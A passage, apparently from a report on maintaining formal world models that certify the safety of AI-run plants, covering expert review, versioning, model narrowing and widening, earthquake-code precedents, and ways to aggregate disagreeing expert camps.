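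The equivalent places in a world model are the connections between components, such as the cable that supplies both the pump and the alarm. A model with 100 components has 4,950 pairs, and a reviewer who spent an hour on each would need more than two years of full-time work. Reviewers could start with components that share a location, a power supply, a software supplier or a maintenance crew. They should also visit some plants, because a cable that is missing from the drawings will probably be missing from the model.

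### Stated limits of validity

A component's published conditions of use are only as reliable as the checks behind them. The dispute over Cryspen's software shows how easily a project's claims can differ from what was actually checked.

Bhargavan wrote in February 2026 that no bugs had yet been found in the verified code of libcrux, one of the firm's libraries. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, replied with three in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which uses another name for the firm. One was a lemma under which certain numbers between 0 and 4,095 would fit into a single bit, which can hold only 0 or 1. The project's documentation listed the lemma's module as fully verified. But the module's proofs were slow to check, and according to Symbolic Software, the default settings accepted them unchecked.

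Bhargavan had written that every change to the code must pass verification again before the firm accepts it. Symbolic Software says no automated process ever switched on the full check for slow modules. Symbolic Software has since published a competing library for one of the protocols involved, so it has an interest in the outcome. A public log of which proofs had run, and when, would have made the disagreement easy to settle.

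A steward should therefore have the checking software produce the status label, instead of letting a person type "verified" into a table. Kobeissi found similar kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, but reported that the two projects differed considerably in how well they documented their limits and ran their proofs.

The label should also state how much assurance the model can provide. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0, where assumptions remain implicit in the training data, to Level 5, where the safety claim holds in every possible world. At Level 3, experts have fully audited a model of causes and probabilities. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. One system can combine several levels, so a certificate might depend on an excellent model of the sensor's electronics and a much weaker one of how staff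 respond to the alarm. Operators need to see both ratings, because an average would hide the weaker one.

Software can enforce the limits once people have set them. If engineers validated the pump component for indoor plants below 40°C, a program can reject an application to use it at an outdoor plant in a hot climate, but it cannot determine whether 40°C was the right limit.

### Agreement with what the authors meant

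A consistent model that fits the data can still contain a statement that its developers did not intend. Benzmüller and Ziener (2013) warned about this in *Automated Consistency Checking of Expressive Ontologies*, in the case of translations of SUMO and Cyc into simpler logics, because a translation can be consistent without being faithful to the original.

The errors are often small. The first of the three bugs Symbolic Software reported was a wrong rounding constant in a specification, apparently copied from the function above it. In one setting, the specification returned 832 for an input of 0, when the correct output was 0. The program itself used the right formula. A completed proof would have exposed the mismatch, but Symbolic Software reports that the build settings skipped that proof as well.

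Back-translation is one way to find such errors. In Mei and Douglas's method, one AI system translates the formal statement into plain English, and a second compares the translation with the original text. The first system does not see the programmers' comments, because it might otherwise repeat what they meant to write instead of what they wrote. Where possible, separate software also evaluates both sides of an equation at sample points.

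In a test on 471 statements, some deliberately altered to resemble past errors, the whole method, including the check for empty proofs, accepted 5 of the 289 incorrect statements. When the models judged the statements directly, GPT-5.5 accepted 28 of the incorrect ones and Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 72. The models did worse when they judged 16 statements at a time, with GPT-5.5 accepting 45 of the errors. Newer models may well do better, but reviewers should probably not give an AI judge a long component all at once.

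Because it was more cautious, the method also flagged 45% of the correct statements. At that rate, human reviewers of the earlier component with 2,000 parameters would spend 450 hours checking about 900 correct ones. Checking all 2,000 by hand would take 1,000 hours.

Reviewers can also use test cases, checking that a specification rejects answers they know are wrong. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification requires only that the answer is not negative, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it. A reviewer can catch the problem by testing the list 5, 3, 7 with the answer 0, which the specification wrongly accepts.

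Their experiments suggest that the problem is common in AI-written code. When they reproduced an earlier method of generating verified programs, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on one benchmark. Of those, 94.7% contained no stated guarantee about the program's output, and only 1.9% had a guarantee that referred to a separate specification. The other programs may still have been correct, but the "verified" label was little evidence that they were. The researchers' own method required such a reference every time, and 11% to 15% of the resulting programs still failed hidden tests.

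Reviewers can test a world model against past accidents. If a pump and its alarm once failed together in a flood, the model should give a reasonable probability to the same joint failure at a similar plant. A domain expert can also watch simulated sequences of events, as ARIA planned, and notice when something absurd happens. This expert should not be the person who drafted the component, because that person already knows what it is supposed to mean.

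### A second model for comparison

The owner of an American nuclear plant builds a model of how equipment failures and human errors could lead to an accident, and other experts review it against a published standard. The regulator also keeps its own plant models, which it can compare with the owners'.

A published standard lists what a complete model should contain, so teams reviewing different plants apply similar criteria. It also makes omissions easier to see. If the standard requires a section on shared power supplies, a reviewer will notice when there isn't one. But a standard can leave out things its writers didn't know about, and a model can meet every requirement and still have the wrong figure for a sensor.

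An independent model can expose a wrong figure even if no one knows where to look. If the owner calculates a yearly risk of 10⁻⁷ and the regulator 10⁻⁵, they can compare assumptions until they find the one that explains the difference. This works less well if both models use failure rates from the same database or wiring from the same drawings, because any mistakes in those sources will appear in both.

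A steward could not afford a complete second model, but it could commission one for the components that affect the most certificates, from authors who have not read the original. Agreement between the two models would be useful evidence. Where experts disagree about the science itself, as they do about earthquake hazards, comparing the models will only reveal the dispute.

### Who may accept a contribution

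Somebody must decide when a component has passed its review. In Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean, anyone may propose an addition and a wide group of reviewers comments on it, but only a limited group of maintainers can approve and merge it. Lean checks the proofs automatically, so people can concentrate on whether the definitions are right and useful to others.

Mei and Douglas describe Mathlib as the most trusted and widely used library of its kind, and attribute that trust to careful human review. They also say this review slows progress and leaves gaps in coverage. AI-written contributions make this bottleneck worse.

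Several teams have responded by using AI agents to build separate libraries. Mei and Douglas's agents completed about 1,000 entries, a tenth of their reference work, with two person-months of labour. Every entry must pass the checks at each stage or go on a list with an explanation of what went wrong. An AI auditor makes simple corrections and leaves the difficult cases to people. Corrected entries must pass the checks again. Only a human expert can approve an entry that has failed the checks, for instance because the printed source contains an error.

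A steward could combine the two arrangements. AI-written components would enter an experimental library that anyone could use for research, and certificates could rely only on components that maintainers had moved into the main library. The maintainers would need paid time for this work. They should publish their reasons for each approval, because the decision will affect the plant's operators and neighbours.

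A safety model needs stricter rules about who can merge changes than a mathematics library such as Mathlib, because an error in the model could help an applicant get a permit. At least two maintainers should approve each component, and none of them should have helped write it or work for an applicant. The same rule should apply to later changes.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

Even a good review misses some errors, and the overlap between two reviewers' findings gives a rough idea of how many. Suppose Alice and Ben check the same component without talking to each other. Alice finds 20 errors and Ben finds 15, 10 of which Alice also found.

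Ben found 10 of Alice's 20 errors, or half. If he was equally likely to find any error in the component, his 15 errors are also about half of the total, which must then be about 30:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

If two reviewers working independently find 20 and 15 errors in the model, and 10 of these are the same, together they have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, so about 5 remain. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

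With such small numbers, chance greatly affects the estimate. An overlap of 8 would have given an estimate of 37.5 errors, with about 10 unfound, while an overlap of 12 would have given 25, with 2 unfound.

Similar training causes a more serious problem. Suppose Alice and Ben are both mechanical engineers, and the component contains another 20 errors about wiring that neither of them knows how to recognise. Their lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 30, but the true total would be 50, with 25 errors unfound instead of 5. The estimate also comes out too low in less extreme cases, such as when both reviewers easily spot the obvious errors but struggle with the subtle ones, because their lists overlap too much. The problem could be even worse with two AI reviewers trained on similar text.

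A third reviewer with different training can test the estimate. Suppose Carla, an electrical engineer, finds 12 errors. If the total were 30, the 25 known errors would be five-sixths of it, so about 10 of Carla's 12 should already be on the list. If only 6 are, the new estimate is 25 × 12 / 6 = 50. This estimate is also rough, because Carla will be better at finding wiring faults than valve faults, but it shows that the original figure was much too low.

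The estimate can err in the other direction if the reviewers divide the work. If Alice concentrates on the pump and Ben on the sensor, their lists will barely overlap even if they find nearly everything. The calculation makes sense only if both read the whole component.

A steward should publish the estimate as a probable minimum, with the reviewers' backgrounds. It should also record which errors would have changed a verdict, since 20 misspelt labels matter less than one missing cable. If Carla's list is mostly new, the component needs another reviewer before any certificate depends on it.

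## Changing the model without breaking earlier approvals

Reviewers will miss some errors, so the steward will have to change the model after operators have obtained certificates under it. Operators would resist even good corrections if every change voided every certificate, but if old certificates always stayed valid, plants would keep running on assumptions that the steward knew to be wrong. The steward therefore needs a way to tell which certificates a change affects.

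### What each version must record

The record of each version should contain the exact text of the model, the evidence for each assumption, the names of the authors and reviewers, and a list of every certificate that depends on that version. It should also identify the software that ran the model, because a different program may give a different answer.

The US Geological Survey, which maintains the national earthquake hazard model, already keeps part of such a record. Its data catalogue records that one set of results came from version 6.1.1 of the model and versions 2.6.7 and 1.7.5 of two supporting programs. The entry also lists the dataset that these results replaced and the one that later replaced them. An engineer who finds old results can tell what produced them and whether they are still current.

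The list of certificates that depend on a component is harder to keep, because many depend on it indirectly. The pump's certificate might use a component about pumps, which uses another about power supplies, which uses a flood map. A correction to the map could undermine the pump's certificate even if its file never mentions floods. Other certificates cite a component but use only part of it. Suppose 500 certificates cite the pump component, but only 60 of the proofs use its statement about floods. If the checker records which assumptions each proof uses, the steward can leave the other 440 alone when that statement changes.

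A good record would also show how far each figure could move before the certificate failed. For the pump, the sensor figure can rise to 1%. When the steward accepts a higher figure, a simple search would find the plants that no longer pass.

### How ARIA wants people to edit a model

In an April 2024 call for proposals, Dalrymple asked for a modelling language that allowed small updates, or "patches". A patch to one component should require only small changes to the whole model and to the certificates, so that correcting a pump's failure rate, for example, would mean redoing a few steps of a proof instead of starting again. In his February 2025 call, he added that the software should use cryptography to protect stored models from tampering and permissions to control access.

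Programmers already do something similar when they copy code into a branch, change it there and merge the result back. But the usual tools compare lines of text, so they can miss a conflict in a world model. Suppose the pump is on circuit A and the alarm is on circuit C. One engineer's patch moves the pump to circuit B, and another's moves the alarm there too. The patches change different lines, so a text-based tool merges them without a warning, and the two devices now share a circuit.

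Ammann wants the toolkit to merge structured objects instead, and to report a conflict by naming the constraint the merge would violate. Here, that would be the requirement that the pump and alarm have separate supplies. A reviewer would find this far more useful than two highlighted lines of text, provided somebody had written the requirement down.

She also wants the database to be able to reject changes submitted without a proof. Every theorem in it would then be true, as long as the proof checker and the axioms were correct. The checks would be incremental, so adding a fact wouldn't require rechecking everything else. This would protect the model's conclusions from careless edits, but not its assumptions, so the steward would still have to control who may enter the sensor figure and on what evidence.

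In Ammann's design, each AI agent works on its own copy of the model, and the copies synchronise later. This lets many agents explore ideas during drafting without waiting for each other, but relying on unsynchronised copies would be dangerous for a safety gate, because a plant with an outdated copy might accept a certificate that the steward had already withdrawn. The steward therefore needs a single official sequence of releases, and the gate's software should check a certificate's current status before relying on it.

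### Why certificates survive narrowing but not always widening

A certificate of the kind ARIA planned makes a claim about every possibility in the model. Dalrymple's 2024 call defined a system as correct if the probability of harm stays within the limit "for all models in the class". If C is the set of possibilities and L is the limit, the certificate proves that

ψ(π, m) ≤ L for every m in C.

If the steward replaces C with a subset of it, the old proof covers every remaining possibility, so the claim still holds without a new check. If the steward instead adds a possibility, the old proof does not cover it, and someone has to check whether the system is also safe there.

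For the pump, the yearly risk is 10⁻⁴ × s, where s is the share of pump failures in which a shared cause also disables the sensor. If the model allows any s from 0.1% to 1%, the worst case is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶. This equals the limit, so the plant gets its certificate. Widening the range to 0.1%–10% raises the worst case to 10⁻⁵ and voids the certificate, although nothing at the plant has changed. Narrowing the original range to 0.1%–0.5% lowers the worst case to 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the certificate stays valid.

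The amount of text a patch adds or removes doesn't show whether it narrows or widens the model. For example, adding the sentence "this site never floods" narrows the model by excluding every possibility that involves a flood, and deleting that sentence widens it again.

Software could often make this classification. Dalrymple wanted the language to support proofs about how two models relate, including a proof that one model allows everything the other allows. One such proof would preserve all 500 certificates. He also wanted proofs that two models differ by no more than a stated amount, which would help after a small widening. If a patch can't raise any plant's risk by more than 2 × 10⁻⁷, a plant with a worst case of 5 × 10⁻⁷ still meets the limit.

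Wrongly narrowing the model can still do harm. Suppose the steward mistakenly excludes shared power failures. Certificates issued before the change remain sound in this respect, because their proofs covered those failures. The danger comes from certificates issued afterwards, which a good version record would identify.

### Claims that the rule does not cover

Some claims can fail after narrowing, even though the model has fewer possibilities:

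- **Averages.** Suppose the model gives equal weight to sensor figures of 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%, and the specification limits their average to 1%. The average is 0.87%, so the plant passes. If the steward removes the 0.1% figure, the average rises to 1.25% and the plant fails.
- **Claims that something can happen.** A certificate might state that under at least one possibility the plant can restart within an hour of a shutdown. Narrowing could remove the only possibility in which it does.
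- **Comparisons between separate worst cases.** Suppose the AI system's worst case is 10⁻⁶ and a human operator's is 2 × 10⁻⁶, so a certificate states that the AI system is no more dangerous. If the steward removes the possibility that made the human look bad, the human's worst case might fall to 5 × 10⁻⁷. The claim then fails, although the AI system is as safe as before.

The rule also assumes that the system and the specification stay the same. If an AI system uses the world model to plan its actions, updating the model may change how the system behaves, and the old certificate would then describe the system's previous behaviour. Redefining "harm" to include pollution changes the specification, so the old certificate no longer shows that the system meets it.

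A narrowing can remove every possibility if it contradicts something else in the model. All the certificates would then remain valid but guarantee nothing, because a contradiction proves anything, so the steward has to repeat the consistency checks after each narrowing.

Many changes add some possibilities and remove others, such as moving the range from 0.1%–1% to 0.5%–2%. The steward can treat this as a widening to 0.1%–2% followed by a narrowing to 0.5%–2%, and apply the procedure for each.

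| Change | Existing certificates | Earlier refusals | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | Remain valid | May become passes | Slow, with strong evidence |
| Widening | Need checking | Remain refusals | Fast, with a plan for running systems |
| Both at once | Need checking | May become passes | Widen first, narrow later |
| New wording, same possibilities | Remain valid | Remain refusals | Fast, once software proves the two versions equivalent |

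### A slow route and a fast route

Removing a possibility from the model lets more systems pass, so a mistake can put people in danger. The steward should need evidence against that possibility, independent reviewers, and enough time for outsiders to object. Adding a possibility can only make approval harder, so the main risk of a mistaken addition is usually wasted money. A credible mechanism and some supporting evidence should be enough to add a possibility temporarily during a fuller review.

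Both routes can hurt honest companies. Slow narrowing keeps a safe plant idle while reviewers read the evidence, although inspecting that plant may solve the problem sooner. Fast widening can take away the certificate of an operator who has followed every rule. Some operators will have built with little margin because they needed none under the earlier model.

A developer could also exploit a light review of small narrowings by requesting many in a row. Eleven successive cuts of 20% would bring the sensor figure down from 10% to 0.86%, low enough for the plant to pass. Reviewers should therefore compare each request with the figure at the last full review. A developer might also describe a narrowing as a bug fix, which is a good reason to let software classify changes. Any change the software can't classify should go through the slow route and trigger a check of existing certificates.

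The fast route would appeal to a company whose plants have separate power supplies, because adding shared power failures to the model could shut down its competitors. Such a proposal might well be right, so the company's motive is no reason to reject it, but the company should have to disclose its interest. An operator could also hide an incident that would lead to a widening. Penalties for concealment would help, as would giving operators who report promptly more time to make repairs. If the steward announced a widening months in advance, developers would rush to apply under the old range, so the steward should stop issuing certificates under that range on the day of the announcement.

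### Earthquake science and building codes

The United States has had to keep its rules for earthquake-resistant buildings stable while the science changes. The USGS seismic hazard model estimates how often the ground at each location will shake with a given strength. Before its 2023 model, USGS had published versions in 1996, 2002, 2008, 2014 and 2018, according to its *2018 United States (Lower 48) Seismic Hazard Long-term Model*. Engineers do not use each new version immediately. The Building Seismic Safety Council, a voluntary body that represents the building community, sets rules for turning the model into maps of design values. Carter and Yuan, two of the council's leaders, explain that its recommended provisions feed into a national standard, ASCE 7, and then into the International Building Code, which local governments can adopt.

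A new USGS model takes years to reach the building code. The council planned for the 2018 model to inform provisions in 2020, a standard in 2022 and a code in 2024, by which time USGS had a newer model. EERI's annual meeting notice, *2026 NEHRP Recommended Seismic Provisions*, describes a similar schedule, with provisions due in 2026 and expected to reach the building code in 2030. The delay gives engineers time to test the changes and learn the new rules, but builders use older science in the meantime.

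The Building Seismic Safety Council's *BSSC Project 17 Final Report* (2019) describes trouble caused by frequent revisions. New maps for the 2015 provisions changed most design values by less than 20%, but some of the changes moved in the opposite direction from recent ones. The council's committee rejected the maps at first and adopted them only after USGS revised them. The ASCE 7 committee also rejected them at first but eventually accepted them.

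Small changes mattered because the rules put buildings into six categories, from A to F, by expected shaking and the building's use. Near a boundary, a slightly different value could move a building into a category with different construction rules, and the next edition of the code might move it back. Some local governments skipped an edition because they expected the next one to be less strict, so they could also miss important technical improvements. These shifts affected only a small part of the country, but that part included Memphis, St. Louis and Charleston.

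A steward could expect plants near the risk limit to postpone an unpopular release of the model. It should therefore publish urgent safety corrections separately, so that nobody can avoid them by delaying a release.

The council considered averaging each new map with earlier ones. This would have damped swings that later research reversed, but it would also have delayed the full effect of a newly discovered fault by several editions. Some members objected to using models they knew to be wrong. The council dropped the idea for this cycle because it was impractical to combine with another change to the maps. Averaging would be a poor choice for a safety gate. If two old versions put the sensor figure at 1% and a new one puts it at 10%, the average is 4%. A plant that can tolerate 5% would keep its certificate even though it is unsafe by the best current estimate.

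The council recommended a separate map of the building categories instead. USGS would continue to update the shaking values, but the committee could leave a category boundary where it was if the change fell within the model's uncertainty. This is a better precedent because it keeps the scientific estimates current and makes it clear when the committee has chosen to hold a requirement steady. A steward could let an existing plant keep its certificate when a recalculated risk is slightly above the limit. But that would mean accepting more risk, so the body responsible for the limit should decide how much more before anyone applies.

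An earlier episode shows why the record should include the reasons for a rule. Around 2009, new equations for ground motion gave lower values than expected in parts of the western United States. In response, the council's experts defined design shaking by its strongest horizontal direction, which brought the values back to roughly their earlier levels. Later equations raised the estimates again in some of these places, but the new definition remained, so design values rose substantially. Each decision was reasonable on its own. If the record had linked the definition to the lower estimates, later reviewers would have known to reconsider both together.

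A change in accepted risk can also coincide with a change in the science. Mazzoni (2025), in *USGS-ground-motions Interactive Maps*, presented a proposal to an ASCE 7 committee to adopt the 2023 model and raise the target for the risk of collapse from 1% to 1.5% in 50 years. Her maps show how both changes together affect design values, and how the new target alone affects them. A steward should require this separation for every release, because a more lenient limit could otherwise hide the effect of scientific updates that raise the estimated risk.

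The size of a patch may also give little idea of its consequences. Jaiswal, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the U.S. Geological Survey’s earthquake shaking hazard forecasts*, compared six updates of the agency's hazard model. Between the 2018 and 2023 versions, the number of people in areas with a 2% chance of very strong shaking in 50 years rose from 111.8 million to 159.2 million. They conclude that small changes in estimated hazard can produce larger changes in risk. Before each release, a steward should therefore report how many plants would lose or gain approval and how many people live near them.

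The council's provisions apply to new buildings, so a new map does not by itself cancel an existing building's approval. There is much less reason to let AI systems keep their old approvals indefinitely, because an operator can often restrict or replace an AI system within days, while rebuilding a tower is expensive.

### Releases, corrections and withdrawals

Narrowings can wait for scheduled releases, perhaps once a year. The steward would publish a draft several months ahead, with the evidence and the expected effect on certificates. Experimental changes could stay in a research version until ready. *2023 U.S. 50-State National Seismic Hazard Model* describes a similar division that USGS planned for its latest model, with a public version for building codes and a research version that could contribute to later public ones.

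Emergency corrections should only widen the model, and they can be crude at first. Late in the work on the 2015 provisions, engineers discovered that the standard formula poorly described shaking on soft soil in large earthquakes. In the interim, the provisions required a special study for buildings that sway slowly on such soil, with an exception that in some cases allowed designers to double the standard values instead. The Project 17 committee then worked out a full replacement that would give separate values for more types of soil and a wide range of building periods. A steward could likewise enter 10% for the sensor on the day it learned of a shared cause, and refine the figure later.

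An emergency correction should stay in force until the reviewers decide on it, and they should have a deadline for deciding. If it expired automatically after, say, 90 days, a possibility would be removed from the model without any evidence against it, and a company could make that happen by delaying the review.

The steward then has to deal with the plants that are already running. Stopping them at once may be wrong, because people need water and a sudden shutdown has dangers of its own. If N plants continue for T years at a yearly risk r above the limit L, the expected number of additional harmful accidents is

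N × T × (r − L).

For 1,000 plants at a risk of 10⁻⁵, a two-year transition adds 1,000 × 2 × 9 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.018 expected accidents, or about a 1-in-56 chance of an additional accident. If the risk were 10⁻³, the plants would add the same number of expected accidents in about a week. The length of the transition should therefore depend on the size of the error, and the body responsible for acceptable risk should decide how many added expected accidents to allow. Twenty engineers who each inspect two plants a week would need 25 weeks to inspect all 1,000, so they should start with the plants that have the highest risk or the most neighbours.

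During the transition, the certificate's public status should change from "valid" to "under review", and operators might have to post staff beside the pump in case the alarm fails. A plant that passes its inspection would get a new certificate. If an operator misses the deadline or cannot make the plant safe, the steward withdraws the certificate and the regulator applies the legal consequences. The operator should be able to appeal, but an appeal should not by itself extend the deadline.

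A rollback restores an earlier version of a component, and the correct procedure depends on the change it reverses. If that change narrowed the model, the rollback widens it again, so it can happen quickly. Certificates issued before the narrowing already cover the restored possibility, but those issued since need checking. A rollback that reverses a widening narrows the model and should normally go through the slow route. An obvious slip, such as typing 10% for 1.0%, could be an exception if a second person confirms the error from the original evidence.

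A rollback can be limited to one part of a model. *Mean Seismic Hazard Curves and Uniform-Hazard Ground Motion Values* (Altekruse, Powers and Milner, 2026) describes the revisions USGS released in August 2026 to the 2023 earthquake model. USGS returned to an earlier weighting for the part that estimates earthquake rates in the central and eastern states from the pattern of past earthquakes, while also correcting some fault rates and changing other parts. It published two sets of results for the lower 48 states, one of which includes a further change for very soft soil. The various datasets support different uses in building codes, so a user can't simply pick the latest file. For the same reason, certificates would need to name the exact release, especially if delays in adopting releases led to national forks.

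### When observations contradict the model

Some revisions will begin when the run-time monitoring ARIA planned detects observations that contradict the model. The programme also planned tools to help people update a model after a counterexample. The steward would need rules for deciding whether an alert is caused by a problem with one plant or with the model.

Suppose the model allows a probability of up to 1% that the sensor is down when the pump fails, and the sensor is down in two of the next ten pump failures. The chance of finding it down in two or more of the ten is about 0.4% if the probability is 1%, and 26% if it is 10%. That result is about 60 times as likely at 10%, which is easily enough to justify an emergency widening of the model's range.

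But pumps fail so rarely that the monitor should also watch for earlier signs, such as a brief power cut that affects the pump and alarm at once. If the plant's file lists separate power supplies for the two devices, an inspector should compare the file with the wiring. If the wiring differs, the fault is local and the steward suspends that plant's certificate. If the wiring matches, the model has left out something that can cut power to both devices and may exist at every plant, so the steward should widen the model for all plants.

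Not every alert should have this effect. If software tests 2,000 parameters every month, and a correct parameter triggers an alert once in 1,000 tests, the steward will receive about two false alarms a month. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but delay the detection of real errors. A sensitive threshold makes sense for starting an investigation and a stricter one for changing the model, except where the possible harm is severe.

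Neither the operator nor the AI system that runs the plant should be able to edit or filter the logs before the steward sees them. A lack of alerts, like an accident-free record, is poor evidence for narrowing the model.

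## Settling disagreements between scientific camps

After an alert shows that the pump and its alarm can lose power together, experts may agree that the model needs changing but disagree about the new figure. Some may belong to scientific camps, groups that each defend one model of a contested matter against the others. The steward can't wait until one camp persuades the rest, because plants are running and the gate can't check their certificates without a model.

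Before choosing a procedure, the steward should find out what divides the camps:

- They may disagree about data, for instance whether the sensor in an incident report had failed or a maintenance crew had switched it off. An audit of the records can settle this.
- They may accept the same records but disagree about causes. One camp sees two unrelated faults on the same day, and another sees a single power cut. An engineer can often find out by cutting the power and watching what happens.
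- They may disagree about scope, such as whether the model should cover somebody sabotaging the alarm. No measurement can settle this, because it is a decision about what a certificate promises.
- They may disagree about values, such as how strong the evidence of a danger must be before it stops a plant. That decision belongs to the body responsible for acceptable risk.

The camps may not know which of these divides them. The steward can ask each camp to repeat its calculation with the other's records. If the results match, the camps disagreed only about data. If two camps calculate the same risk and still disagree about the permit, they probably disagree about values, and more research on pumps won't help.

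### Voting on one assumption at a time

The obvious way to end an argument among experts is to vote. Suppose three experts, Dana, Emil and Farah, have to decide whether the sensor is down in more than 1% of pump failures. They agree that this is true if and only if the pump and sensor share a power supply and power cuts cause more than 1% of pump failures.

| | Shared power supply? | Power cuts cause over 1% of pump failures? | Sensor down in over 1% of pump failures? |
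|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | No | No |
| Emil | No | Yes | No |
| Farah | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects what follows from the two together. The plant fails if the steward takes a vote on the conditions and works out the answer from the results, but passes if the steward takes a vote on the answer directly. Entering all three majority opinions in the model would create a contradiction, which would let every plant pass.

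Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts where several judges decide a case together. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give another example, in which three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that they can afford it. Yet all three vote against buying it, because each doubts a different one of these points. A vote on the reasons would therefore commit the company to buying a guard that none of them wants to buy.

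List and Pettit prove that replacing majority rule with another voting rule does not remove the problem. If a procedure accepts every combination of consistent individual opinions, gives each person the same influence and treats each proposition the same way, it cannot guarantee a group opinion that is complete, is free of contradictions and includes everything that follows from it. The proof needs only two people and two propositions, along with the statement that both propositions are true and the statement that they are not both true.

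A group can escape by giving up one of these requirements, and each escape has a cost for a steward:

- It can hope that opinions line up. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, shows that the paradox disappears if they do. The experts must be able to stand in a row so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. With an odd number of people, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. Camps that differ only in their general pessimism might line up like this, but Dana, Emil and Farah do not in any order.
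- It can give one person the authority to decide, which makes that person's opinion the model.
- It can vote only on the premises and deduce the rest. This suits a formal model, in which a verifier does the deducing. But people may disagree about which statements are the premises, and the result may be one that every expert rejects.
- It can demand a very large majority. With k propositions, a majority of more than (k − 1)/k avoids contradictions. For the three propositions in the table, this is more than two-thirds, so all three experts would have to agree and the group would decide nothing. For a component with 2,000 parameters it would be more than 99.95%.

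List and Pettit expect that leaving statements undecided would paralyse most groups. This is less of a problem with a formal world model, because its users can leave a statement undecided and require the plant to be safe whether the statement is true or false. This amounts to keeping every model in a credal set.

### Averages, medians and worst cases

List and Pettit's theorem covers yes-or-no judgments, not degrees of confidence. Experts who state probabilities can average them instead, but averaging one parameter at a time can cause a similar problem.

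Suppose one camp thinks the pump fails with probability 10⁻⁵ per year and that the sensor is down in 10% of those failures. Another camp puts these figures at 10⁻³ and 0.1%. Both calculate a yearly risk of 10⁻⁶, so both would let the plant run. Averaging their figures gives 5.05 × 10⁻⁴ for the pump and 5.05% for the sensor, and multiplying these averages gives a risk of about 2.55 × 10⁻⁵. The plant now exceeds the risk limit by a factor of about 25 under a model that neither camp believes. The steward should therefore ask each camp for a complete calculation and average only the final risks.

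Even then, the verdict depends on the rule. Suppose three camps accept that the pump fails with probability 10⁻⁴ per year but disagree about the sensor:

- The optimists think it fails independently and is down in 0.1% of pump failures, which gives a risk of 10⁻⁷.
- The moderates allow for rare shared causes and say 1%, which gives 10⁻⁶.
- The pessimists think shared causes are common and say 10%, which gives 10⁻⁵.

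A panel gives the optimists a weight of 0.6, the moderates 0.3 and the pessimists 0.1. The weighted average is

0.6 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.3 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.36 × 10⁻⁶,

which is above the limit of 10⁻⁶. To find the weighted median, the panel lists the risks from lowest to highest and stops where the accumulated weight reaches half. The optimists already have 0.6, so the median is 10⁻⁷.

If the panel excludes the pessimists, it must rescale the remaining weights to 2/3 and 1/3. The average falls to 4 × 10⁻⁷, and the plant passes.

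| Rule | With all three camps | Without the pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per camp on the permit | Passes, by two votes to one | Passes |
| Weighted average | 1.36 × 10⁻⁶, fails | 4 × 10⁻⁷, passes |
| Weighted median | 10⁻⁷, passes | 10⁻⁷, passes |
| Worst case | 10⁻⁵, fails | 10⁻⁶, passes |

Both rules that fail the plant do so only because the pessimists were admitted. The pessimists have a tenth of the weight but contribute almost three-quarters of the average. If the other two camps keep their two-to-one ratio, the plant passes when the pessimists' weight is 6.25% or less. Nobody can estimate such a weight precisely enough to justify refusing the plant at 7% and approving it at 6%.

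The weighted average has the best theoretical justification. If each weight is the probability that a camp is right, the average is the overall probability of harm, and a limit on the probability of harm should apply to that overall figure. But the weights are opinions too, and pumps fail too rarely for anyone to judge from a camp's record how much weight it deserves.

The median protects the result from a single extreme opinion, but for the same reason it does not reflect how bad the minority thinks things are. If the pessimists raised their estimate to one death every hundred years, the median would still be 10⁻⁷, while the average would rise to about 10⁻³. The median is therefore a poor rule for a safety gate, because a 10% chance that a plant is deadly is a good reason not to open it.

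Using the worst case across the camps avoids having to weight them, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever decides which camps to include. Applicants will quickly learn which rule favours them, so the body responsible for acceptable risk should choose the rule before anyone applies.

### Keeping every defensible model

If the steward keeps all three models in a credal set, nobody has to choose between them. No weighted average of the models' risk estimates can exceed the highest estimate, so a plant that passes in the worst case passes under any weighting, and the camps don't need to agree on the weights.

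The camps may also agree roughly on the weights. Suppose they all accept that the pessimists deserve between 2% and 5% of the weight, with the rest divided two to one between the optimists and the moderates. The average risk then lies between about 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ and 8.8 × 10⁻⁷, and the plant passes across the whole range. If the upper end of the range of weights were 10%, the plant would fail. The steward could store this range of weights in the credal set instead of the three bare models. This is less cautious than using the worst case, but it needs much less agreement than a single set of weights.

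In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a rule that gradually removes models as evidence counts against them. They imagine a committee of wise people with different theories that fit the data equally well, one of which is correct. If the members vote with equal weights, the one with the correct theory may be outvoted. If the committee follows the member who predicts the most harm, it can't underestimate the danger, but that member's theory may be barely plausible. Their solution is to look for a theory that is both cautious and plausible.

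In the simpler version, each theory has a weight that rises or falls by Bayes' rule as data arrive. The program multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm it predicts, and adopts the prediction of the theory with the largest product. For the three camps, the products are 6 × 10⁻⁸, 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. The pessimists' product is the largest, so the program puts the risk at 10⁻⁵ and the plant does not pass.

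Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the prediction chosen in this way is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source, and it gives no general figure for how much data is enough.

In this example, the pessimists would stop determining the verdict once their weight fell below a tenth of the moderates'. That would take 13 pump failures in a row in which the sensor worked, which would take about 130 years in a fleet of a thousand pumps.

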